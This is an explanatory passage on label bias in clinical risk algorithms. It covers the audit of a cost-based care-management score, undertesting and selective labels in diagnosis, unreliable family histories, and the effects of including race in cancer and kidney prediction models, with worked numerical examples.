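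### Where the figure of 46.5% comes from

The most widely quoted result of the 2019 audit is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimate comes from a simulated exchange of patients and does not measure the effect of a better label.

Under the commercial score, 17.7% of patients above the 97th percentile were Black. The simulation repeatedly replaced a White patient above that threshold with a Black patient below it who had more chronic conditions. It stopped when the next White patient to be removed was as sick as the next Black patient to be added.

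A small example shows how this differs from ranking everyone by illness. Suppose a programme has ten places and 18 candidates.

| Candidates | Number of conditions each patient has |
|---|---|
| White, selected | 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 |
| Black, selected | 5, 6 |
| White, not selected | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Black, not selected | 3, 4, 4, 5 |

Two of the ten selected patients are Black. Replacing the healthiest selected White patient with the sickest excluded Black patient gives the place to a sicker person three times (a patient with two conditions is replaced by one with five, then two by four, then three by four). The replacements stop there because the next two patients both have three conditions, and five of the ten selected patients are now Black. Selecting the ten sickest candidates instead would admit everyone with five or more conditions, only three of whom are Black. The replacements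 admit only Black patients, so they leave out four White patients with five conditions.

The simulation also relied on the conditions that patients turned out to have, which no model knows in advance. For both reasons, 46.5% is not a forecast of the Black share that a model trained on illness would produce. The label experiments trained such a model, and the Black share rose from 14.1% under the cost model to 26.7%. The baseline was 14.1% rather than 17.7% because the team had retrained the cost model on the hospital's own data, whereas the manufacturer had used a national dataset.

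Mullainathan's undated slides, *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, describe the same kind of exchange but give the result as 36.1%. They do not explain the difference. This discrepancy is another reason to treat 46.5% as a measure of how unequal the ranking was, rather than as the expected effect of a repair.

### What doctors corrected

The score alone did not decide enrolment, so doctors could in principle have made up for its errors. Of the patient-years in the data, 1.3% led to enrolment, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black.

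To see what the doctors had added, Obermeyer and colleagues kept the actual enrolment rate at each score percentile but picked patients at random within it. The patients picked this way were 18.3% Black. The team concludes that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. However, the Black share of patients actually enrolled was less than one percentage point higher, and the team's own test (P = 0.83) gives no reason to think the difference was more than chance.

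| Way of choosing the 1.3% | Black patients | Share of all active conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random within each score percentile | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Most predicted conditions within each score percentile | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted conditions | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The patients who enrolled had no more illness in total than a random selection of patients with the same commercial scores. A model trained on conditions could have found much sicker patients at those scores, so the records contained useful information that enrolment decisions did not reflect.

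This doesn't show that the doctors judged badly. Eligibility also depended on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient attended and whether they lived in a nursing home. Doctors may also have looked for patients likely to take part and improve, which a count of conditions would not capture. But on these figures, a hospital could not rely on medical review to undo the effect of the label.

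### The manufacturer's replication

After finishing its study, the team contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The problem was therefore unlikely to be limited to one hospital.

The researchers and the manufacturer then tried replacing future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. They kept the same patients, inputs and training process, and again left out race. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The figures are totals for a whole dataset, so they do not give the gap for a typical patient. They come from an experiment and do not show that any hospital received a corrected score.

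Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that developers can fix this kind of bias by changing the label, without special statistical methods. Two years later, Obermeyer and Mullainathan gave wider advice with new co-authors in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), which drew on work with dozens of healthcare providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes their view, based on experience rather than a count, that algorithms aimed at the wrong target are "far more common" than algorithms with the other kind of bias they describe. The playbook tells organisations to concentrate on the target, since a model that predicts a biased proxy will be biased whatever its inputs.

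The choice of inputs also affects how much harm a biased label does. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) kept cost as the label on the synthetic data but removed past costs and demographic details from the inputs. At every programme size they tried, more Black patients and more people who went on to have at least three chronic diseases were enrolled with the reduced model. Developers who cannot get a better label may therefore be able to reduce the harm by changing the inputs.

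### When cost is the right target

Developers had practical reasons to choose cost. Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost efficiently summarizes how many needs a person has, appears in many datasets and requires no cleaning. Cost was also the industry standard. When the Society of Actuaries, a US professional body, compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

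Predicting cost can also be defended in principle. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) distinguishes developers who use cost as a stand-in for need from those who want to find expensive patients to reduce spending. Developers with the second aim want to predict cost itself, and the audited score was well calibrated for cost. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that care management aims partly to save money, and they call the manufacturer's choice reasonable.

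But a programme can save only part of a patient's total cost. Much of the spending on a person with kidney failure, for example, would continue however well nurses coordinated the care. According to the audit, these programmes work mainly by preventing crises that lead to emergency visits and hospital stays, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost is therefore closer to the financial aim than total cost. Of the three retrained models, the one that predicted avoidable cost captured the most of it (21.5%) and selected more Black patients than the total-cost model. The conditions model captured almost as much avoidable cost as the total-cost model (18.2% against 18.7%). On these figures, a hospital interested only in preventing expensive crises had little reason to choose total cost as the label.

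The savings from care management are uncertain. *Impactability Modeling for Reducing Medicare Accountable Care Organization Payments and Hospital Events*, a study of case management for older Americans, reports little evidence that such programmes save money. *Active Redesign of a Medicaid Care Management Strategy*, from a programme for low-income patients in North Carolina, describes mixed results and a growing literature that links savings to choosing the right high-risk patients.

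Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that algorithms trained on badly measured proxies can reproduce racial bias and spread it on a larger scale. They consider this mechanism distinct from other forms of algorithmic bias and harder to detect. In the audited case, the title's A was cost and its B was need. The criticism has less force against an organisation that openly aims to predict cost, but the care-management score's stated goal was to identify complex health needs.

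An organisation that does want to predict cost still has to defend that aim. If it offers extra care to the people it expects to spend most on, patients who have had less care than they needed will tend to miss out again. Accurate prediction does not settle whether that is acceptable. Adebamowo and colleagues separate whether a variable measures what its users claim from whether it is ethically appropriate to measure that thing. Cost fails as a measure of need on the audit's evidence, but that objection does not apply when the aim is to predict cost, and the argument is then about what the programme is for.

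### Need is not the same as benefit

Even a perfect measure of need might not identify the people whom a programme would help most. Define a patient's benefit as

benefit = risk of a hospital stay without the programme − risk with it

Suppose the programme would lower one patient's risk from 60% to 55% and another's from 30% to 15%. The first patient is at greater risk, but the second patient's risk would fall by three times as many percentage points.

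Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, which turns a difficult question about cause and effect into a simpler prediction task. *Targeting patients for multimorbid care management interventions* provides some evidence against this assumption. It reports that predictive models find higher-risk patients than doctors' referrals do, but that preventive care is less likely to succeed for these patients. Success depends on whether patients are willing and able to take part and whether the programme can address their problems.

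Some researchers therefore propose predicting benefit directly, an approach known as impactability modelling. This is difficult because a patient's record shows what happened with the programme or without it, never both. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising research on "target specification bias", points out that decision-makers often care about such counterfactual quantities, which no dataset contains. Analysts have to infer them from background knowledge and from comparisons between people who did and did not receive the care.

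Those comparisons can also be affected by label bias. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) used the synthetic data to examine how well high cost identifies people with many chronic conditions, with both thresholds set at the 55th percentile. The proxy's false positive and false negative rates differed substantially between patients who had enrolled in the programme and those who had not. An analyst who compared the two groups' costs to estimate the programme's effect on health could mistake this difference in error rates for a benefit.

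Even when a model predicts benefit, someone has to choose how to measure it, and that choice can favour one group. Suppose preventing the same crisis saves a hospital $10,000 for a patient in group A but $8,000 for one in group B, because it would have spent less on treating the group B patient. A model that ranks people by money saved will favour group A even if both patients would gain equally in health.

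The audit shows that Black and White patients with equal scores were not equally ill, but it does not prove that every sicker Black patient below the threshold would have benefited more than a healthier White patient above it. There is also a case for directing help by need even when the benefit is uncertain. *Targeting patients for multimorbid care management interventions* calls this principle vertical equity, under which people with greater needs receive greater resources.

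### Diagnosed conditions are a proxy too

The conditions label also has a weakness, because a chronic condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. In the example of the two groups with different spending, the programme might instead admit anyone with at least four recorded conditions. Doctors record every condition in group A but may miss some in group B.

| Label and cut-off | Actual conditions needed, A | Actual conditions needed, B |
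|---|---|---|
| Cost of $8,000 | 4 | 5 |
| Four recorded conditions, if doctors record all of B's | 4 | 4 |
| Four recorded conditions, if doctors record 80% of B's | 4 | 5 |

If doctors record only 80% of the conditions in group B, changing the label from cost to recorded conditions does not reduce the disparity, because spending on group B was also 80% of spending on group A. A new label reduces the disparity only if it understates the group's illness by less than the old one did.

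Under-diagnosis of this kind is a realistic concern. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) trained a model to predict whether a doctor had told people they had diabetes, then compared its scores with whether they actually had the disease. The model underestimated risk in every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The paper also notes that Black patients see primary care doctors less often than White patients with similar health.

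If doctors at the audited hospital also missed more illness in Black patients, the true gap at equal scores was larger than the 26.3% in recorded conditions, and a model trained on recorded conditions would still leave some of the disparity in place. The blood-pressure and blood-sugar results support the audit's main conclusion without relying on diagnoses, but they come only from people who visited a clinic or had a blood test.

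Modenesi and colleagues note that the flaw in the cost label could be detected only because an outcome better aligned with health need was available. To detect a flaw in the conditions label, researchers would need measurements from patients whom doctors had not already chosen to test.

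## Outcomes that are missing or wrongly recorded more often for one group

A label for exactly the outcome a care team wants to predict can still be biased if doctors detect that outcome more reliably in one group than in another.

### How missed diagnoses move the threshold

Suppose doctors miss a share f of the true cases in a group and record those people as healthy, but never record a healthy person as ill. For patients with a true risk of r,

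recorded risk = (1 − f) × r

A model that predicts recorded diagnoses perfectly will output this lower figure. If a clinic treats everyone whose predicted risk is at least t, then

true risk at which treatment starts = t/(1 − f)

With a threshold of 20%, the effect is as follows.

| Share of cases missed, f | Predicted risk when the true risk is 30% | True risk at which treatment starts |
|---|---|---|
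| 0 | 30% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 24% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 40% |

A patient with a true risk of 30% gets treatment in a group where doctors miss a fifth of cases, but not in a group where they miss half. As with the cost score, checking calibration against the label does not reveal the problem. Missing this many cases is realistic, since about 30% of people in England with type 2 diabetes or hypertension have no diagnosis, according to *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, treatment would start at a true risk of about 29%.

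The derivation assumes that the model can tell the groups apart. Suppose it cannot, and 90% of patients belong to group A, where f is 0.2, while 10% belong to group B, where f is 0.5. The model then learns from combined data in which doctors miss 23% of cases, and treatment starts at a true risk of 26% for everyone. That threshold is much better for group B, where it would otherwise be 40%, and slightly worse for group A, where it would otherwise be 25%. This is why *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) found that underdiagnosis harmed the underdiagnosed group more when images revealed group membership more clearly.

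Random errors that are equally common in both groups shift the true risk at which treatment starts by the same amount in each. If doctors miss 20% of cases everywhere, treatment starts at a true risk of 25% in both groups, and the clinic can undo the shift by lowering its threshold from 20% to 16%. The shift is also equal when errors run in both directions. If a clerk enters the wrong outcome for a random 10% of all patients, patients with a true risk of r have a recorded risk of 10% + 0.8 × r, so a recorded risk of 20% corresponds to a true risk of 12.5% in either group.

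Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, distinguish uniform errors from those whose frequency depends on the true outcome, the group or the individual patient. They also explain why errors can do harm even when their rate is equal across groups. If 10% of patients have a disease and a test misses a tenth of them, only 1% of labels are wrong, but nobody with a negative result can be sure of being healthy. A group with more illness will have more missed cases, even if the test misses the same fraction of cases in every group.

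### Kidney disease that doctors find late

The formula uses a single f for each group, but doctors are more likely to find advanced disease than early disease. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues studied this in 123,460 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, who had no diagnosis of chronic kidney disease at the start. The early stages cause no symptoms, and doctors usually find them through a urine test. In any six months, patients without the disease or in its early stages had about a 2.5% chance of being tested, compared with 58% for those in the late stages. Progression from early to late disease took about four years on average. Many "missed" cases are therefore late diagnoses, and if the label covers five years, someone diagnosed in year six counts as healthy.

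Diabetes affected testing far more than sex, ethnicity or deprivation did. The odds of a urine test were about ten times as high for patients with diabetes. They were 31% lower for women than for men, 49% higher for non-White patients and 11% higher for people in the most deprived areas. The researchers suspect that doctors were responding to other illnesses that the analysis did not include. A group that is disadvantaged in other ways does not always have less complete labels.

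The team then estimated how many diagnoses there would have been if doctors had tested everyone as often as the best-monitored patients. The estimate was 55% higher than an ordinary model predicted for people without diabetes, and 13% higher for people with diabetes. Both figures depend on the team's statistical model of how the disease progresses, since nobody tested all the participants.

### When untested patients count as healthy

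Developers often define an outcome by a laboratory result and label everyone without a result as negative. For example, many definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, require a blood culture. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) examines what happens when doctors order such tests more often for one group.

Their causal set-up has five variables: the patient's group, the features, the test decision, the true condition and the recorded label. The group and the features both influence whether a doctor orders a test. The features influence whether the patient has the condition, and in one version the group does too. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the label is

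recorded label = true condition × tested

A sick person without a test therefore gets the same label as a healthy person.

Chang and colleagues use "disparate censorship" for a difference between groups in overall testing rates and "undertesting" for a lower testing rate in one group among patients at the same risk. Either can occur without the other. In this example, doctors test 40% of each group but test high-risk patients less often in group B.

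| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients (40% are ill) | 250, all tested | 500, 60% tested |
| Low-risk patients (4% are ill) | 750, 20% tested | 500, 20% tested |
| Overall testing rate | 40% | 40% |
| Patients who are ill | 130 | 220 |
| Ill patients whom a test identifies | 106 | 124 |
| Share of cases missed, f | 18% | 44% |

Comparing overall testing rates would reveal no problem, although doctors miss more than twice as large a share of cases in group B.

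The simulations used two groups of equal size, ten features per patient and a known rule that determined who was ill. A second rule determined who got a test, with a separate threshold for each group. The researchers trained models on the recorded labels and evaluated them against the true condition. They compared AUC between the groups and also measured a cross-group AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a random ill patient in one group higher than a random healthy patient in the other.

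If the groups had the same features and the same relationship between features and illness, undertesting would cause no gap, because the model could not treat their members differently. The simulations covered cases where one of these conditions fails.

In the first case, one group had riskier features. As doctors required stronger signs before testing this high-risk group, the share of its members with wrong labels rose from 0 to 68%. AUC fell from 0.990 to 0.900 in this undertested group. It also fell in the fully tested group, from 0.983 to 0.850, probably because a single model learned one rule from both groups' labels. The gap in AUC between the groups grew from 0.007 to 0.050, and the cross-group gap grew from 0.04 to 0.17.

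Undertesting the low-risk group did little harm to the model's ranking of patients. Even when doctors missed nearly all of that group's cases, the AUC gap stayed at about 0.01. Most cases were in the high-risk group, where the labels were correct, so the model could still learn to recognize illness.

In the second case, the groups had similar features but illness presented differently, as heart attacks can in women and men. In one version, the researchers rotated the rule for illness by 90 degrees in four of the ten features for one group, but tested both groups by the rule that suited the other. AUC was 0.977 in the group that the testing rule suited and 0.914 in the other. Raising the testing threshold for the second group lowered its AUC to 0.763. Doctors who apply the same criteria to everyone can therefore still produce biased labels if the criteria describe only one group's symptoms.

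The theory predicts no gap in this second case if doctors' testing decisions within each group follow the same order as true risk. That result holds only with unlimited data. In the simulation, heavy undertesting lowered AUC to 0.834 even without rotation. The proofs also assume that the features separate ill from healthy patients perfectly and that doctors test by strict thresholds. Chang and colleagues say it is unclear how far these assumptions hold in practice.

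These results concern only ranking. If doctors miss half of one group's cases at every level of risk, the ranking within that group doesn't change, but treatment still starts at a true risk of 40%. Avoiding harm therefore requires stricter conditions than equal AUC does.

### How much testing rates differ by race

The same study included 337,630 hospital admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients in Boston. Black patients were less likely to have blood counts, blood cultures, chest X-rays and several other common tests. The comparison did not adjust for how ill the patients were, so it does not show that Black patients received fewer tests than they needed.

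A later study came closer to comparing patients with equal risk. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing*, matched emergency visits by Black and White patients on age, sex, main complaint and triage score, a nurse's rating of how urgent the case was. The matched data covered 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Ann Arbor, Michigan.

| Test | White patients, Boston | Black patients, Boston | Difference, Boston | Difference, Ann Arbor |
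|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Troponin (a sign of heart damage) | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |

Before matching, the gap in blood count testing at the Boston hospital was 9.1 points, so the matched characteristics accounted for most of it. The direction of the gap also depended on the test, so a label based on blood cultures might miss more infections in Black patients, while one based on troponin might miss more heart damage in White patients.

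The remaining gaps are much smaller than those in the simulations. If infected patients received blood cultures in the same White-to-Black ratio as everyone else, 10.3 to 9.5, a threshold that corresponds to a true risk of 20% for White patients would correspond to about 21.7% for Black patients. The gap among infected patients could be larger or smaller, because the study could not determine who was infected. Matching on triage score could also hide some undertesting if nurses underrate the urgency of Black patients' symptoms, although the results were similar without the score.

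### Learning from incomplete tests

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, studied how a model might recover true risk from such labels. They assume that the recorded features and group capture everything that links a doctor's decision to the patient's illness. For patients with the same features and group, it follows that

recorded risk = probability of a test × true risk

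If 30% of such patients have a test and 6% of them all have a positive result, their true risk is 6%/30% = 20%.

The method first trains a model only on tested patients and uses it to estimate the missing labels. It then refits the model so that its predictions, multiplied by the probability of being tested, also agree with the recorded labels. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stabilize.

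In one set of simulations, a quarter of patients had a test, and the group with half the disease rate was twice as likely to get one. Treating untested patients as healthy gave a median AUC of 0.657. Training only on tested patients gave 0.815, and the new method gave 0.787. But when the researchers varied the relationship between features and illness, the model trained only on tested patients had an AUC of 0.623 in the worst case, compared with 0.768 for the new method.

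The researchers also used records of 5,301 intensive-care patients, about 90% of whom had a blood culture. They treated the sepsis labels as true and then hid some of them. In the main comparison, the new method had a median AUC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on every label. Better labels could not have helped much more, because the features predicted sepsis poorly.

### How testing can create a false association

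Training only on tested patients avoids labelling sick people as healthy, but it creates a problem called selective labels, in which outcomes are known only for people selected by an earlier decision, who may differ from everyone else. Treatment decisions can have the same effect. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes patients in hospital after a cardiac arrest, for whom treatment decisions determine whether anyone observes a recovery. A model's accuracy among patients with known outcomes can therefore differ from its accuracy among the rest.

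*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) showed that selection can even reverse a model's ranking. It studied acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart that includes heart attacks and unstable angina. Some forms leave clear traces on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but others may not. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by catheterisation, threading a thin tube into the heart's arteries. They choose patients for it partly on symptoms and blood tests that a model reading only the ECG does not receive.

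Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal-looking ECG and 1,000 have an abnormal one. In each group, 100 patients have a form of the disease that the ECG cannot detect. Another 200 patients in the abnormal group have a form that it can detect. Doctors test 90% of the patients with abnormal ECGs. Among those with normal ECGs, they test 80% of the ill, whose symptoms are worrying, and 4% of the healthy.

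| | Ill, normal-looking ECG | Ill, abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Tested patients | 80 of 116 (69%) | 270 of 900 (30%) |
| Untested patients | 20 of 884 (2%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

Among patients tested for a disease, those with a normal ECG are more likely to have it, because they had some other strong reason to be tested. A model trained on tested patients learns to treat a normal ECG as a sign of higher risk. It predicts well for tested patients but wrongly ranks untested patients with normal ECGs as higher risk than those with abnormal ones. Adding more records of tested patients would only reinforce this error.

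The simulation produced a reversal only when selective testing was combined with undetectable disease. When 70% of cases were undetectable and testing was fully targeted, AUC among untested patients fell to 0.38, worse than guessing. A model trained only on the detectable cases remained useful.

The team then trained three ECG models on catheterised patients at a US hospital. The label was whether the patient received a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. Among these patients, AUC ranged from 0.740 to 0.770. Untested patients had no such label, so the researchers checked whether the scores predicted major cardiac events within 30 days. AUC for these events ranged from 0.381 to 0.478, so patients with higher scores tended to have fewer events. The untested set was also far larger, with 65,854 emergency visits compared with 2,437 in the tested set.

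This comparison changes the outcome as well as the patients, so it cannot isolate the effect of testing. Some cardiac events are unrelated to a missed diagnosis, and not every missed diagnosis leads to an event. A second experiment gives more direct evidence about the label. The researchers trained models on different diagnoses in patients from Chongqing, China, who had all had their arteries examined, then applied the models to the untested US patients.

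| Diagnosis used as the label | AUC for cardiac events in untested patients |
|---|---|
| Heart attack from a blocked artery | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with the classic ECG pattern (STEMI) | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that pattern (NSTEMI) | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.310 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.517 |

Unstable angina can occur with a normal ECG, and it made up about 70% of the acute coronary syndrome cases in the Chongqing training data. A label that combined it with heart attacks was clinically valid but nearly useless for untested patients.

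Selective testing may not explain the whole reversal. Among catheterised US patients, the unstable angina model also tended to give lower scores to those who had cardiac events than to those who did not (AUC 0.402). This may be because its negative examples included people with heart attacks, so it learned to give low scores to ECGs that showed a heart attack.

Schubert and colleagues compare tested with untested patients, not racial groups, so their results do not show that ECG models disadvantage any race. The mechanism still matters for groups that doctors test at different rates. Suppose that, among the example's patients with normal-looking ECGs, doctors test half as many ill patients and half as many healthy ones in group B as in group A. Then 40 of group B's 58 tested patients would be ill, the same 69% as in group A, so an audit of tested patients would find no difference between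 the groups. But 60 of group B's 942 untested patients would be ill, compared with 20 of 884 in group A.

### Arrests as a label for crime

Police records can have the same flaw, but the harm falls on the group with the more complete records. Suppose people in two groups are equally likely to commit a crime, but police arrest 80% of offenders in one group and 50% in the other. If judges detain anyone whose predicted risk of arrest is at least 20%, they will detain people in the first group whose true risk of committing a crime is at least 25%, but people in the second only if it is at least 40%. Wrongful arrests would raise the first group's recorded risk further if they were also more common there. The low clearance rates that Chouldechova cites make large differences in arrest rates possible but do not show that they exist. Bail decisions also create selective labels. *Performative Prediction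 with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that courts see whether defendants reoffend before trial only if judges release them.

### What records can reveal about people never tested

In the earlier example, 30% of patients with certain features were tested, and 6% of all patients with those features tested positive. The estimate of 20% true risk assumes that tested patients are as likely to be ill as untested patients with the same features. Without that assumption, the true risk could be anywhere from 6%, if every untested patient is healthy, to 76%, if every one is ill. The assumption is false if doctors decide whom to test partly from symptoms missing from the record. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for comparisons between algorithms and human decisions. If the decision-maker saw unrecorded information,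 the data can only narrow the answer to a range. An exact answer requires that selection depend only on recorded information and that every kind of person have some chance of being selected.

Giving more weight to tested patients who resemble untested ones does not remove this limit. When Schubert and colleagues based the weights in their simulation only on the model's input, AUC among untested patients stayed at 0.378. It rose to 0.638 when the weights also used the clinical signs that had prompted testing, but hospital records often lack those signs.

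If doctors never test a certain kind of patient, those patients are always labeled negative, whatever their true risk. Even the method of Chang and Wiens cannot learn their risk from these labels, so any prediction for them extrapolates from people unlike them.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues state that features and recorded outcomes alone cannot reveal whether doctors underdiagnose one group, but records of who was tested and how advanced the disease was at diagnosis can help. If one group's cancers are consistently more advanced at diagnosis, doctors have probably missed earlier cases. Deaths and emergency admissions are recorded even for people who never had the test, but they are imperfect signs of missed disease. Researchers can also compare doctors who see similar patients but test at different rates, which reveals some of the cases missed by those who test less. For patients whom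 no doctor would normally test, the most direct evidence would come from testing a random sample.

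## Patient information that is less reliable for one group, and the use of race as a predictor

Even when the outcome is recorded perfectly, a model can underestimate one group's risk because its inputs are less reliable for that group. Family history is often unreliable because it enters the record only if a doctor asks about it and the patient knows the answer.

### When family histories are missing

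Suppose 30% of people in each of two equally large groups have a family history of a disease. These people have an 8% risk of the disease, and everyone else has a 2% risk. Medical records include the family history for 90% of those who have one in group A, but for only 50% in group B.

| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Family history on record | 270 | 150 |
| Family history missing from the record | 30 | 150 |
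| No family history | 700 | 700 |
| Cases among people with no recorded history | 16.4 | 26 |
| True risk with no recorded history | 16.4/730 = 2.2% | 26/850 = 3.1% |

A model that cannot tell the groups apart gives everyone without a recorded history the same score of 2.7%, which is too high for group A and too low for group B. If group B made up only a tenth of the population, that score would be 2.3%, almost right for group A and further off for group B.

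Suppose a clinic screens people whose predicted risk is at least 3%. With this model, it will screen only people with a recorded history and will miss 43% of cases in group A and 68% in group B.

Adding group membership to the inputs corrects the two averages. But the clinic would then screen everyone in group B, including 700 people whose true risk is 2%, because it still would not know which 150 people have a family history missing from their records. Asking patients about their relatives would work better. With complete records, the clinic would screen 300 of every 1,000 people in each group and find 24 of the 38 cases.

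Missing histories also make family history look less informative than it is. A family history multiplies risk by 4, but a recorded one appears to multiply it by 3.6 in group A and 2.6 in group B.

### Family history and colorectal cancer

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, looked for this pattern in 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 who had never had colorectal cancer. The data came from a study that recruited mainly from community health centres in the south-eastern United States. Of the adults analysed, 69.1% were Black and 30.9% were White.

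Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history of the cancer (5.9% vs. 8.4%) and more likely to say they did not know (7.2% vs. 4.4%). Yet a slightly larger share of them developed the cancer within ten years (1.5% vs. 1.3%). After adjustment for age, a reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants but made no detectable difference among Black participants (odds ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.29).

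The researchers then built two models using family history, age, sex, screening history and lifestyle. One was race-blind, and the other added a term for Black race and let the effect of family history differ by race.

| | Race-blind model | Race-adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio for family history, White participants | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Odds ratio for family history, Black participants | 1.26 | 1.02 |
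| AUC, all participants | 0.606 | 0.613 |
| AUC, Black participants | 0.608 | 0.611 |
| AUC, White participants | 0.612 | 0.613 |
| Black share of the top half of predicted risk | 66.1% | 74.4% |

The race-blind model underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants, while the race-adjusted model was better calibrated for both. AUC hardly differed between the two, but the choice of model would meaningfully affect who gets screened. The Black share of the high-risk group also rose when the researchers narrowed it to the top quarter, tenth or hundredth.

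It is less clear how much of this comes from missing family histories. Suppose 10% of Black participants had a family history, with the same effect as among White participants, but only 5.9% reported it. The odds ratio would fall only from 1.74 to about 1.69, because participants with unreported histories would be a small part of the comparison group. An odds ratio near 1 therefore needs a further explanation, such as people misreporting which cancer a relative had, a real difference in what family history predicts, or chance. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of misreporting may contribute. Their finding held when they coded "don't know" answers differently, changed the definition of the outcome, and adjusted for education, income and insurance.

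The race-adjusted model also gave Black participants with no reported family history 38% higher odds of cancer than White participants with none. Zink and colleagues think this difference reflects several factors besides family history, including access to screening and care. They added both race terms at once, so the rise from 66.1% to 74.4% shows the effect of including race, and correcting for unreliable family histories may explain only part of it.

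A smaller study of advanced bowel growths, *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race and neighbourhood socioeconomic status*, found a similar pattern. Family history predicted these growths in European Americans (odds ratio 1.83), but the selection procedure left it out of the model for African Americans. This is weak support, because such procedures can also drop a useful predictor when there are too few cases.

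### Leaving race out of other cancer models

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 patients in southern California who had undergone surgery for colorectal cancer. Within three years the cancer had returned in 9.5% of White patients and in 12.5% to 13.8% of patients in the other groups. The researchers compared a race-neutral model with one that included race and let the effect of race vary with the stage of the cancer. They flagged patients with a predicted risk of at least 5%, choosing a low threshold because missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test.

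| Group | False negative rate, without race | False negative rate, with race | False positive rate, without race | False positive rate, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer on several measures. Their best evidence is that it largely corrected poor calibration for Black patients. The race-neutral model had overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk Black patients.

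The other results are more mixed. The gap between the best and worst false negative rates narrowed only from 8.9 to 7.6 percentage points, while the gap in false positive rates widened from 5.6 to 17.8. Differences in AUC shrank mainly because the AUC for Black patients fell from 0.79 to 0.76. Including race slightly improved net benefit, a measure that weighs correctly flagged patients against false alarms, for Hispanic and Asian patients but slightly reduced it for Black and White patients.

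Fitting a separate model for each group did not help either. AUC fell in every group, and Khor and colleagues suspect that the smaller groups had too few patients.

Race made a bigger difference in a US model of advanced breast cancer. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model performance* (Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used data on 931,186 women. Among those screened every year, the model without race predicted 61% as many advanced cancers as occurred in Black women, and 28% more than occurred in Asian women. Including race raised the share of Black women with advanced cancer who were rated intermediate or high risk from 47.5% to 75.3%. But it also raised the share of all Black women in those categories from 24.1% to 58.5%, and most of them would never develop advanced cancer.

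Poor calibration does not always change many decisions. Coots and colleagues found that their diabetes models gave 94% of people the same screening recommendation whether or not they included race. Most of the others were close to the threshold, where screening brings little benefit or harm. Including race improved the overall result by 0.2% on a simplified measure of costs and benefits.

### Kidney function and access to transplants

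The strongest case against race adjustment comes from kidney medicine. Doctors usually estimate how well the kidneys filter blood (eGFR) from the level of creatinine, a waste compound. In 1999 a new equation added an adjustment for Black patients, which raised their estimates by about 16% to 21%, according to *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026). The adjustment rested on studies with few Black patients and a false theory about their creatinine levels, according to *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

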